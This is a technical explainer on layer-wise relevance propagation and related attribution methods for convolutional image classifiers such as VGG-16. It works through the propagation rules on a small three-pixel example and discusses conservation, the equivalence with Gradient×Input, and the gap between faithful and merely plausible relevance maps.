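# Layer-wise relevance propagation and its softmax-gradient variants for explaining convolutional neural networks

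## What does a relevance map of an image classifier claim to show?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single decision of an image classifier. It passes the score that a neural network gave to one class backward through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel of the image holds a share of it. That share is the pixel's relevance, which can be positive (evidence for the class) or negative (evidence against it). A relevance map shows the relevance of every pixel, usually as a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method for both neural networks and the older bag-of-words classifiers, which pool many small local features of an image into one summary. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance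 Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) introduced softmax-gradient LRP (SGLRP), which changes only the output values from which the backward pass starts and is designed to subtract the evidence for competing classes.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, ran LRP on photographs that showed a zebra and an elephant and for which the network's top class was "zebra". The map of the pixels that led to the "zebra" output highlighted both animals and was almost identical to the map for "African elephant". Most people would expect the "zebra" map to highlight only the zebra. Gu and colleagues concluded that LRP is not class-discriminative, meaning that its map does not move to different evidence when it is computed for a different class. How serious this is depends on what one takes the map to show, which the literature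 does not always make clear.

### From pixels to a probability

That experiment used VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman built for the ImageNet competition and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). It has become the standard network for testing explanation methods, largely because its structure is simple. It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 classes. The ImageNet dataset used for it has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The copy that Iwana and colleagues used classified 69.63% of images correctly.

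Nearly every neuron in VGG-16 does the same small calculation. It multiplies each incoming activation aⱼ by a weight wⱼₖ, adds up the products and a constant bₖ (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero:

aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ)

The cut-off at zero is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input only from a small patch of the layer below (3 × 3 positions in VGG-16), and the same set of weights, called a filter, applies at every position. Each filter therefore produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Max-pooling layers, placed between convolutional layers, keep only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height of the grid.

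VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers and five pooling layers, over which the grid shrinks from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7 and the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 512. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The first two have 4,096 neurons each and the last has 1,000, one per class. The network has about 138 million weights.

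The 1,000 numbers that come out of the last layer are the logits, written z. They are raw scores with no fixed scale, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. For the class t that one wants to explain,

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Suppose the logit for "zebra" is 12, the logit for "African elephant" is 11, and the other 998 logits are too low to matter. Softmax then gives the zebra 73% and the elephant 27%. If the elephant's logit fell to 8, the zebra's probability would rise to 98%, even though its own logit hadn't changed. Explaining the zebra's logit is therefore different from explaining its probability, because the elephant's pixels can affect the probability without affecting the logit.

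LRP usually explains the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) also used the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they searched for synthetic images that maximise a class, because lowering the other classes' scores can by itself raise a probability. SGLRP deliberately takes those other scores into account.

### Other ways to score pixels

Attribution is the general name for giving each input a number that stands for its part in an output. LRP is one attribution method among many, and the papers that test it tend to compare it with some of the following:

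- The gradient map, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, is the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel, without its sign (for a colour image, the largest value across the three channels).
- Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative, sign included, by the pixel's own value; *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP in its basic form reduces to this product when all activations are piecewise linear, as ReLU is.
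- Occlusion, from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slides a grey square across the image and records the probability of the correct class at each position.
- Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, computes a gradient but sets the backward signal to zero at any ReLU where either the forward input or the backward signal is negative.
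- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, averages the gradient of the class logit over each feature map of the last convolutional layer, adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights, and keeps the positive part.
- Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map.
- DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares every activation with its value on a chosen reference input, such as an image of zeros, and divides the resulting difference in the output among the differences in the inputs.

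These methods differ in how their maps look and how much computation they need. Grad-CAM's map for VGG-16 has only 14 × 14 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues note that such a map can locate a cat but cannot show that the network used its stripes to classify it as a "tiger cat". Guided Backpropagation does show the stripes, but on their photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for the two classes were nearly identical, much like LRP's maps of the zebra and the elephant. Occlusion requires running the network again for every position of the square, while LRP needs a single backward pass. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) timed both on VGG-16 and measured 2.4 explanations per second for occlusion and 204 for LRP.

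### Sharing, responding, locating

A heatmap laid over a photograph looks much the same whether it shows how the classifier's score divides among the pixels, how the score would change if the pixels changed, or where the object is. People easily confuse these interpretations.

The difference between dividing a score among the inputs and measuring how it responds to changes in them is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the score is Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses this example. The natural share of input i is xᵢwᵢ, since these terms add up to the score. Sensitivity analysis, the family that includes the gradient map, instead returns wᵢ² or |wᵢ|, neither of which depends on the input's value. If xᵢ records whether a feature is present and the feature is absent (xᵢ = 0), its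 share is zero however large the weight, but its sensitivity may be the highest in the image.

The same thing happens in photographs. For an image of class "scooter", Samek and colleagues show a sensitivity map with high values on the empty street. The high values are correct, because painting a motorbike-like shape there would raise the scooter score, but they explain little about why the score is high for the photograph as it stands. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) states that, strictly speaking, gradient methods analyse how the function varies locally and do not explain the prediction.

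Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which the response to change is zero even though there is an output to divide between the inputs. The output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off at 1 once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for both, and removing either one leaves the output at 1, so the gradient map and one-at-a-time occlusion both assign zero relevance to each input. Yet removing both inputs would reduce the output to 0. DeepLIFT, with zeros as its reference, assigns half of the output to each input.

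However, no experiment can check that "half each" split. One can change a pixel, run the network again and measure the effect, although the result depends on the replacement value. No comparable measurement gives a pixel's true share in a nonlinear function. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints, chiefly that the relevances in each layer add up to the score, and noted that many different solutions satisfy them. How LRP divides the score among pixels is therefore partly a matter of convention, and any particular convention has to be justified on other grounds.

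Changing the image gives firmer evidence of what the classifier relies on. When Zeiler and Fergus covered a Pomeranian's face with a grey square, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply. If a ball was still visible, the top class became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

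Neither reading implies that the map will outline the object. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, however, reasoned that the pixels with the largest gradients probably lie on the object, and they entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge with boxes drawn from gradient maps. Their 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner, was respectable for a network trained without bounding boxes. But they had to use colour segmentation to spread each map outward, because the gradient might pick out only the most distinctive part of the object.

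A network can also use evidence outside the object. Samek and colleagues (2016) compared the LRP relevance inside and outside the object's bounding box for the 20 categories of the PASCAL VOC 2007 image collection. Most of the relevance lay inside the box for "airplane" and "sheep", but the surroundings received a much larger share for "chair" and "sofa", presumably because a room is likely to contain furniture.

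If the map is meant to locate the zebra, LRP failed. If it is meant to divide the zebra's logit among the pixels, some relevance on the elephant is not absurd, since an elephant might well count as evidence for an African scene and so for a zebra. It is much harder to believe that two different logits depended on the same pixels in almost the same proportions. Gu and colleagues' result is a problem on any of the three readings, but it is a problem by definition only if the map is meant to locate the object.

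### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. For example, a relevance map that crisply outlines a zebra is plausible even if the network used only part of the zebra.

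Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation can be useful even if it has no connection to how the model works. They imagine a system that marks the "important" words in a text, highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the worst case to be a plausible but unfaithful explanation that someone relies on, such as when a judge reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

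A relevance map can correctly show what a classifier relies on and still look wrong to a viewer. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A map that highlighted a stethoscope would have looked better to most viewers, but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on faces and hairstyles.

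A map's visual appeal is a poor guide even to whether people can tell which object it depicts. In the same paper, 43 online workers viewed maps for photographs containing two objects and identified the object each map depicted. They were right 53% of the time with Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, although Selvaraju and colleagues considered the latter's maps more attractive. With Guided Grad-CAM, they were right 61% of the time.

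Faithfulness is harder to test because there is no known correct explanation to compare a map with. Samek and colleagues (2020) note that an expert would have to understand how the network decides before writing one down. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as a stand-in and measured how well each method's ranking of image regions agreed with it over 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 is perfect agreement. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. It is some evidence, but both correlations are low. The test also assumes that a good map should match how the score changes when parts of the image are hidden, so a method that shares out the score correctly could still do badly on it.

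Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which one can then test, for instance by erasing the parts that supposedly mattered. They do not expect any method to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

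They also rule out two popular ways to evaluate explanations. One is to ask people whether an explanation looks right, but people who could tell would not need the explanation. The other is to score explanations against human labels, which rewards a method for matching people's ideas of what the model should have used. The second objection applies to much of the evidence on LRP and SGLRP, because a common test in this literature, the pointing game, counts a hit when the highest point of the map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. If a network recognised a zebra partly by the grass around it, a faithful map could peak on the grass and score a miss.

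## How is relevance passed backward through a convolutional network?

LRP makes two passes through the network. The first is the ordinary forward pass, which classifies the image and stores every neuron's activation. The second runs from the output back to the pixels. The output neuron for the class being explained starts with relevance equal to its logit, and every other output neuron starts with zero. The class need not be the one the network chose. Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that for a misclassified image, one might start from the correct class to see what evidence the network found for it.

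Every layer below the output then repeats one operation. In the forward pass, neuron i contributed aᵢwᵢₖ to the sum inside neuron k. In the backward pass, neuron i gets back a share of neuron k's relevance in proportion to that contribution. Bach and colleagues call this share a message:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here h runs over all the inputs of neuron k. Since neuron i usually feeds many neurons in the layer above, it receives many messages, and its relevance is their sum:

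Rᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ

Once every neuron in a layer has its relevance, the same two formulas give the relevance of the layer below, and this repeats down to the pixels. A colour pixel has three input values, and adding their relevances gives a single number for the heatmap.

This is the basic rule, LRP-0 (some papers call it the z-rule). The fractions for each neuron k add up to 1, so a layer without biases passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. Individual fractions can still be negative or larger than 1. For example, if a neuron has relevance 4 and its inputs contribute 3 and −1, the messages are 6 and −2. The second message is negative because that input reduces the activation of a neuron that supports the class. If the neuron's relevance were −4, the messages would be −6 and 2, and the second input would count as evidence for the class because it reduces the activation of a neuron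 that counts against the class.

### A network with three pixels

A small network without biases illustrates all of this. Its input image is a row of three pixels with the values 3, 1 and 2. Two filters, each two pixels wide, slide along the row, so each has two positions. Filter A has the weights (1, −1) and responds where the row gets darker from left to right. Filter B has the weights (1, 1) and responds to brightness. After a ReLU, max-pooling keeps the larger of each filter's two activations. The logit is 2A + B, where A and B are the pooled activations.

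At the first position, the filters cover the pixels 3 and 1, so A gives 3 − 1 = 2 and B gives 3 + 1 = 4. At the second position, they cover 1 and 2, so A gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and B gives 1 + 2 = 3. Pooling keeps 2 for A and 4 for B, and the logit is 2 × 2 + 4 = 8.

The backward pass with LRP-0 takes three steps:

1. From the logit to the pooled values. A contributed 2 × 2 = 4 and B contributed 4, so each gets 4 of the 8.
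2. Through the pooling. Both maxima came from the first position, so the neurons there get everything and those at the second position get nothing.
3. Through the filters. Inside A, pixel 1 contributed 3 and pixel 2 contributed −1, for a sum of 2. Pixel 1 therefore gets 4 × 3/2 = 6 from A, and pixel 2 gets 4 × (−1)/2 = −2. Inside B the contributions were 3 and 1, for a sum of 4, and the messages are 3 and 1.

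Adding up the messages gives 6 + 3 = 9 for pixel 1, −2 + 1 = −1 for pixel 2, and 0 for pixel 3. The map is (9, −1, 0), and its sum is 8.

LRP-0 has an awkward denominator. If a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and −2.99, the sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into messages of 300 and −299. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small constant ε. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, write the result compactly, with qₖ standing for the sum Σₕ aₕwₕₖ:

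Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / (qₖ + ε · sign(qₖ))

The sign ensures that ε pushes the denominator away from zero, but some relevance is lost at every neuron. With ε = 1 in the convolutional layer of the example, A's denominator grows from 2 to 3 and B's from 4 to 5, so A passes on two thirds of its relevance and B four fifths. Weakly active neurons lose a larger share, so ε is more than a numerical safeguard unless it is tiny. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used ε = 0.1 in every layer of a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard set of chaotic equations, and describes this value as large enough to damp neurons with small sums and smooth the result.

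The z+ rule avoids cancellation altogether by leaving out the negative weights. With w⁺ = max(0, w),

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺

This rule is also called LRP-α1β0 because it is the case α = 1, β = 0 of a family of rules that weight positive and negative contributions separately. In the example, only pixel 1 contributed positively to A, so it gets all of A's relevance, which is 4. B has no negative weights, so its messages stay at 3 and 1. The map becomes (7, 1, 0), which also sums to 8.

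| Pixel | Value | LRP-0 | ε rule (ε = 1) | z+ rule | Fall in the logit if the pixel becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6.40 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.53 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 8 | 5.87 | 8 | |

Setting pixel 2 to zero raises the logit from 8 to 9, so the pixel was evidence against the class. LRP-0 gives it a relevance of −1, but the z+ rule gives it +1, because the rule keeps the pixel's support for B and discards its larger effect against A. The same can happen in any network with non-negative activations and a positive starting relevance. Every z+ message is then zero or positive, so a z+ map cannot show that a pixel counted against the class.

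The last column also shows that neither rule predicts the effect of removing pixel 1. The logit falls by only 5, because B's larger activation is then the 3 at the second position.

### Convolution, pooling and normalisation

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) treats a convolutional layer as a grid of neurons and applies the same message formula to each one. Neurons that share a filter still send different messages because the activations in their windows differ.

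Because the windows overlap, each input value can receive messages from several of them. In VGG-16, a pixel away from the border lies in nine 3 × 3 windows of the first layer, which applies 64 filters to each window. Each of the pixel's three colour values therefore receives 9 × 64 = 576 messages, many of them zero. In the small example, pixel 2 lay under both positions of both filters and received four messages, two of which were zero because pooling had left the second position without relevance.

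The ReLU needs no rule of its own. Relevance passes through an active neuron's ReLU unchanged. An inactive neuron has an activation of zero, so under LRP-0 or the z+ rule it gets no relevance from a weighted layer above and has none to pass on.

Max-pooling is usually handled by a winner-takes-all rule, which gives all of a block's relevance to the neuron with the largest activation. Bach and colleagues justify this by treating the maximum as the limit of a generalised mean, in which each activation is raised to a power p. In the example, B's two activations were 4 and 3. The first would get 57% of the relevance with p = 1 and 95% with p = 10, and its share approaches 100% as p grows further. Under winner-takes-all, the activation of 3 therefore gets no relevance, which is why pixel 3 has none either, although it is brighter than pixel 2 and produced most of that activation.

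Average pooling is a linear layer in which all the weights are equal and positive, so Samek, Arras and colleagues apply the ordinary rules to it, and each neuron's share of the relevance depends on its activation. Suppose a block holds the activations 6, 2, 0 and 0 and its average has a relevance of 8. The four neurons get 6, 2, 0 and 0. Gu and colleagues instead divided the relevance evenly, which would give 2 to each neuron, including the two inactive ones. They found that maps of GoogLeNet, a network with some average pooling, were less sharp than those of VGG-16. They attributed this to the average pooling, and their even split probably contributed.

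Batch normalisation is absent from the original VGG-16 but common in later networks. During training it rescales the output of each filter using the mean and spread of a batch of images. After training these numbers are fixed, so the layer only multiplies by one constant and adds another, and one can merge both into the convolution before it. Suppose normalisation subtracts 1 from the output of filter A and then divides by 0.5. A filter with weights (2, −2) and a bias of −2 does the same in one step. On the pixels 3 and 1, both versions give 2. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend this merging after training and before running LRP, so that LRP is applied only to convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs and pooling. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) does the same and also rewrites average pooling as an equivalent convolution. As a side effect,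 merging gives the filter a bias even if it had none before.

Local renormalisation, an older kind of normalisation, is harder to merge because it divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the squares of its neighbours and so changes with every image. Binder and colleagues tried two ways of passing relevance through it. The first ignores the layer and passes all the relevance to the neuron being normalised. The second uses a linear approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion), in which strongly active neighbours receive relevance of the opposite sign because they suppressed the neuron. They compared the two by replacing pixels with random colours, most relevant first, and measuring the area under the curve of the falling class score, where a smaller area is better. On the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset with ε = 0.01, the approximation reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47.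 On ImageNet, the difference was larger when the other layers used the ε rule, at 26.84 for ε = 0.01 and 35.84 for ε = 1, but when they used the z+ rule, the approximation did slightly worse than ignoring the layer.

### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

Bach and colleagues presented LRP as distinct from a derivative, and the message formula works even for activation functions that have no derivative. In ReLU networks, however, LRP-0 reduces to Gradient×Input, as *Not Just a Black Box* showed. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) proved this by induction, working down from the output.

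For a network of ReLU and max-pooling layers without biases, the claim is that every neuron k in every layer has relevance Rₖ = aₖgₖ, where aₖ is the neuron's activation and gₖ = ∂zₜ/∂aₖ is the derivative of the explained logit zₜ with respect to that activation.

This is true by definition at the output, because the target's starting relevance is zₜ and the derivative of zₜ with respect to itself is 1. For the other output neurons, the derivative of zₜ and the starting relevance are both 0.

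Now suppose that the claim holds for one layer, and consider the weighted layer below it. If neuron k is active, its activation equals the sum of its inputs' contributions, aₖ = Σₕ aₕwₕₖ. That sum is the denominator of the message formula, so it cancels:

Rᵢ←ₖ = aₖgₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / aₖ = aᵢwᵢₖgₖ

If neuron k is inactive, it has no relevance and sends nothing. Adding up the messages gives

Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σ wᵢₖgₖ, with the sum over the active neurons k.

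The sum equals gᵢ by the chain rule, because the derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. So Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ. In max-pooling, the pooled value equals the largest activation in the block and has a derivative of 1 with respect to it, so the neuron with that activation receives all the relevance. The other neurons in the block have a derivative of 0 and receive none. If a neuron has the largest activation in several overlapping blocks, both its relevances and its derivatives add up. The claim therefore holds one layer down and, by repetition, at the pixels, where each pixel's relevance is its value times the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel.

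This holds for the three-pixel network. Near the given image, A = x₁ − x₂ and B = x₁ + x₂, so the logit is 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (3, −1, 0), and multiplying by the pixel values 3, 1 and 2 gives (9, −1, 0), which matches the LRP-0 map.

The gradient does not exist at exact switching points, such as a tie in max-pooling, so these have to be left out. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) states the precise conditions for networks of linear, ReLU and max units. It also gives a bound for the z+ rule, which does not reduce to the gradient. When the output is positive, a pixel's z+ relevance lies between zero and the absolute value of the pixel times the gradient computed with every weight counted as positive. In the example, the z+ map of (7, 1, 0) stays within the upper limits of 9, 3 and 0.

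The proof relies on the fact that an active ReLU's output divided by its input equals its slope. This is also true of the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of cutting them off. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) notes the equivalence for a leaky ReLU network. A tanh neuron flattens out, so its slope is smaller than that ratio for any non-zero input, and the two methods give different results.

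The equivalence partly supports LRP-0. Kindermans and colleagues point out that for a given image, such a network acts exactly like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. LRP-0 therefore divides the logit as one would divide a linear classifier's score, into each weight times its input. But the equivalence also means LRP-0 has the gradient's weaknesses.

LRP-0's main weakness in a deep network is noise. A small change to the image can switch a ReLU on or off, or change which activation is largest in a pooling block, and the network then computes a different linear function. Suppose pixel 3 in the example rises from 2.9 to 3.1. B's larger activation now comes from the second position, and the logit barely moves, from 8 to 8.1. Yet the LRP-0 map jumps from (9, −1, 0) to (6, −1, 3.1). VGG-16 has millions of places where such a switch can happen. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues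 fed it successive frames of a video of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score did. They note that in the worst case the number of such jumps grows exponentially with the depth of the network. Samek, Arras and colleagues would therefore reserve LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the top few layers of a network.

The z+ rule removes one source of these jumps. In the earlier example, a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and −2.99. Under LRP-0, its messages are 3 and −2.99 times its derivative, and both vanish abruptly if the neuron switches off. Under the z+ rule, the first input receives only 0.01 times the derivative of the layer above, and this shrinks smoothly to zero as the neuron approaches its cut-off. The rule doesn't remove the jumps caused by pooling, however. When pixel 3 rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the z+ map also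 jumps, from (7, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 3.1).

Noise in the image also degrades LRP-0 maps. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons on MNIST handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of random noise to the images. Without noise, the LRP-0 maps were very crisp, partly because LRP-0 multiplies by the input and the background pixels were zero. As the noise increased, the maps got worse, while the plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable. Multiplying by the input brings its noise into the map, and LRP-0 is implicitly based on the assumption that there is none. The crispness of the clean maps is also weaker evidence of a good explanation than it seems, since LRP-0 gives a black background no relevance even if the network relies on its being black.

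### Four lines of code, and what they cost

Samek and colleagues (2020) give a four-step procedure for each layer that works for all three rules and avoids computing the messages one by one. In this procedure, w′ stands for w under LRP-0 and the ε rule, and for w⁺ under the z+ rule.

1. Run the layer forward with the weights w′ and add a small ε: qₖ = ε + Σₕ aₕwₕₖ′.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by the result: sₖ = Rₖ / qₖ.
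3. Send these ratios back through the same weights: cᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ′sₖ.
4. Multiply by the activations: Rᵢ = aᵢcᵢ.

In the example, with the z+ rule and an ε too small to matter, step 1 gives 3 for A and 4 for B at the first position. Step 2 gives 4/3 for A and 1 for B. Step 3 gives 4/3 + 1 = 7/3 for pixel 1, 1 for pixel 2 and 0 for pixel 3. Step 4 multiplies these by the pixel values 3, 1 and 2, which gives (7, 1, 0) again.

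Step 3 would be tedious to program for a convolutional layer, with its shared weights and overlapping windows. Libraries such as PyTorch already implement it, because training a network requires the same backward operation. Automatic differentiation computes cᵢ as the gradient of Σₖ qₖsₖ with respect to the activations, with the ratios sₖ held constant.

For networks whose layers do not form a simple chain, such as those with skip connections, Samek and colleagues describe a version of LRP that changes the forward pass. Each layer computes qₖ and multiplies it by the ratio of the true output to qₖ. The library must treat this ratio as a constant, so the output stays the same but its gradient changes. For example, filter A outputs 3 × 2/3 = 2 at the first position, and the gradient passes only through the 3. Computing the gradient of the whole network once and multiplying it by the image then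 gives the complete LRP map.

Samek and colleagues report that LRP takes only about three times as long as a forward pass. On a graphics processor (GPU), they computed 189 maps per second for ResNet-50, a network with skip connections, which is close to their rate for VGG-16.

This speed depended on better software. When Gu and colleagues began their experiments, the implementation from LRP's developers ran only on CPUs and took 30 seconds to produce one VGG-16 map. Their own PyTorch version took 0.1824 seconds on a single Tesla K80 GPU, about 160 times faster. This cut the time needed to map all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from more than 17 days to about two and a half hours, which made it practical to test LRP on the whole set instead of a few chosen pictures.

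## What does conservation guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In the three-pixel example, LRP-0 and the z+ rule gave different maps, but both maps added up to the logit of 8. This property is conservation, and Bach and colleagues made it the defining condition of LRP. The relevances of every layer must have the same total, which is the output being explained:

zₜ = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = the sum over all pixels

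Here k runs over the neurons of one layer and i over those of the layer below. Bach and colleagues add a stricter condition for single neurons, which is that each neuron passes on exactly what it receives:

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ

The condition on neurons implies the one on layers. A neuron's relevance is by definition the sum of the messages it receives, Rᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ, so

Σₖ Rₖ = Σₖ Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Σᵢ Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ = Σᵢ Rᵢ

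The middle step only changes the order of addition. In the example, filter A sent messages of 6 and −2 under LRP-0, and filter B sent 3 and 1. The total is 8 whether we add the messages by sender (4 + 4) or by receiver (9 − 1). In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) compare conservation to Kirchhoff's first law, by which the current flowing into a junction of wires equals the current flowing out. They note that the principle works for any network without loops, even if its layers do not form a simple chain.

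The converse doesn't hold. If A sent out 5 in total and B sent out 3, the layer total would still be 8, but A would be passing on relevance that belonged to B.

### Many maps with the same total

Conservation fixes only the sum of the relevance scores, so many different maps satisfy it. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, whose score is a bias plus one term for each input. Suppose the bias is zero and the terms are 5 and −3, so the score is 2. Dividing the score in proportion to each term's absolute value gives the inputs 2 × 5/8 = 1.25 and 2 × 3/8 = 0.75. These add up to 2, but the second input now seems to support the class, although it lowered the score by 3. This rule gives every input with a non-zero term the same sign as the prediction. Assigning each input its own term, 5 and −3, also conserves the score, and Bach and colleagues consider it more plausible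 for many classification problems.

Near the input image, the three-pixel network acts like the linear function 3x₁ − x₂, whose terms are 9 and −1 at that image. The sign-blind rule applied to this function would give (7.2, 0.8, 0), which is close to the z+ map of (7, 1, 0). Even (0, 0, 8) has the correct total of 8, although it assigns all the relevance to a pixel whose removal doesn't change the output.

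Further constraints can narrow the choice. For example, Bach and colleagues suggest that when a neuron's relevance and sum are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution should never get a smaller message. This still doesn't determine the exact size of each message.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* treats conservation as one constraint in an optimisation problem. It reports that the rules it tested on VGG-16 all conserved the output up to rounding error, but that their maps differed in their signs, their faithfulness, how well they located objects and how much they depended on the class. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the other maps by 0.06% to 0.11%.

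*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that layer-wise conservation implies completeness, meaning that the inputs' shares add up to a fixed total. DeepLIFT is also complete, as is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the image. Their total is the difference between the outputs for the image and for the reference. LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients differ in how they divide the total.

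Completeness does little to prevent a misleading map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, a method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients is one of their examples of a method with both properties.

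The theorem does not automatically apply to LRP, because a conserving rule need not be linear. For example, with inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the z+ rule gives (2, 0) for the model x₁ − x₂ and (0, 1) for the model x₂. The two models add up to x₁, but the rule gives (3, 0) for x₁, not the sum of the two maps, (2, 1). The theorem still weakens the case for trusting a map just because its total is correct.

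### Where relevance leaks

The proof assumes that all of a neuron's relevance goes to its inputs. Biases break this assumption, because a bias is part of the neuron's sum but belongs to no input. Arras and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron with a constant activation of 1. This neuron receives a share of the relevance but has no inputs to pass it to, so that share never reaches the pixels. The real inputs together receive Rₖ(1 − bₖ/qₖ), where the sum qₖ now includes the bias. A bias with the same sign as the sum therefore reduces the relevance the inputs receive, and one with the opposite sign increases it.

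Suppose the three-pixel network has an output bias of −2, so its logit is 2A + B − 2 = 6. With the bias in the denominator, A gets 6 × 4/6 = 4, B also gets 4, and the bias gets −2. The pixels get (9, −1, 0), as before. These sum to 8, and adding the bias's −2 gives the logit, 6.

An implementation can also leave the bias out of the denominator. A and B then get 6 × 4/8 = 3 each, and the pixels get (6.75, −0.75, 0), which add up to 6. A third option is to spread the bias evenly over the inputs, as Bach and colleagues do for the linear classifier. In the example, pixel 3 would get −0.67 although it contributed nothing.

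| Treatment of the bias | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum of pixels | Held by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the denominator | 9 | −1 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| Left out | 6.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over the pixels | 8.33 | −1.67 | −0.67 | 6 | 0 |

Only the first row equals Gradient×Input, because adding a constant does not change the gradient. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) relies on the first row's convention to prove the link between LRP and gradients. Leaving out the output bias multiplies the whole map by 6/8, which a heatmap's colour scale would hide. In hidden layers the factor differs from neuron to neuron, so the choice also affects the map's pattern.

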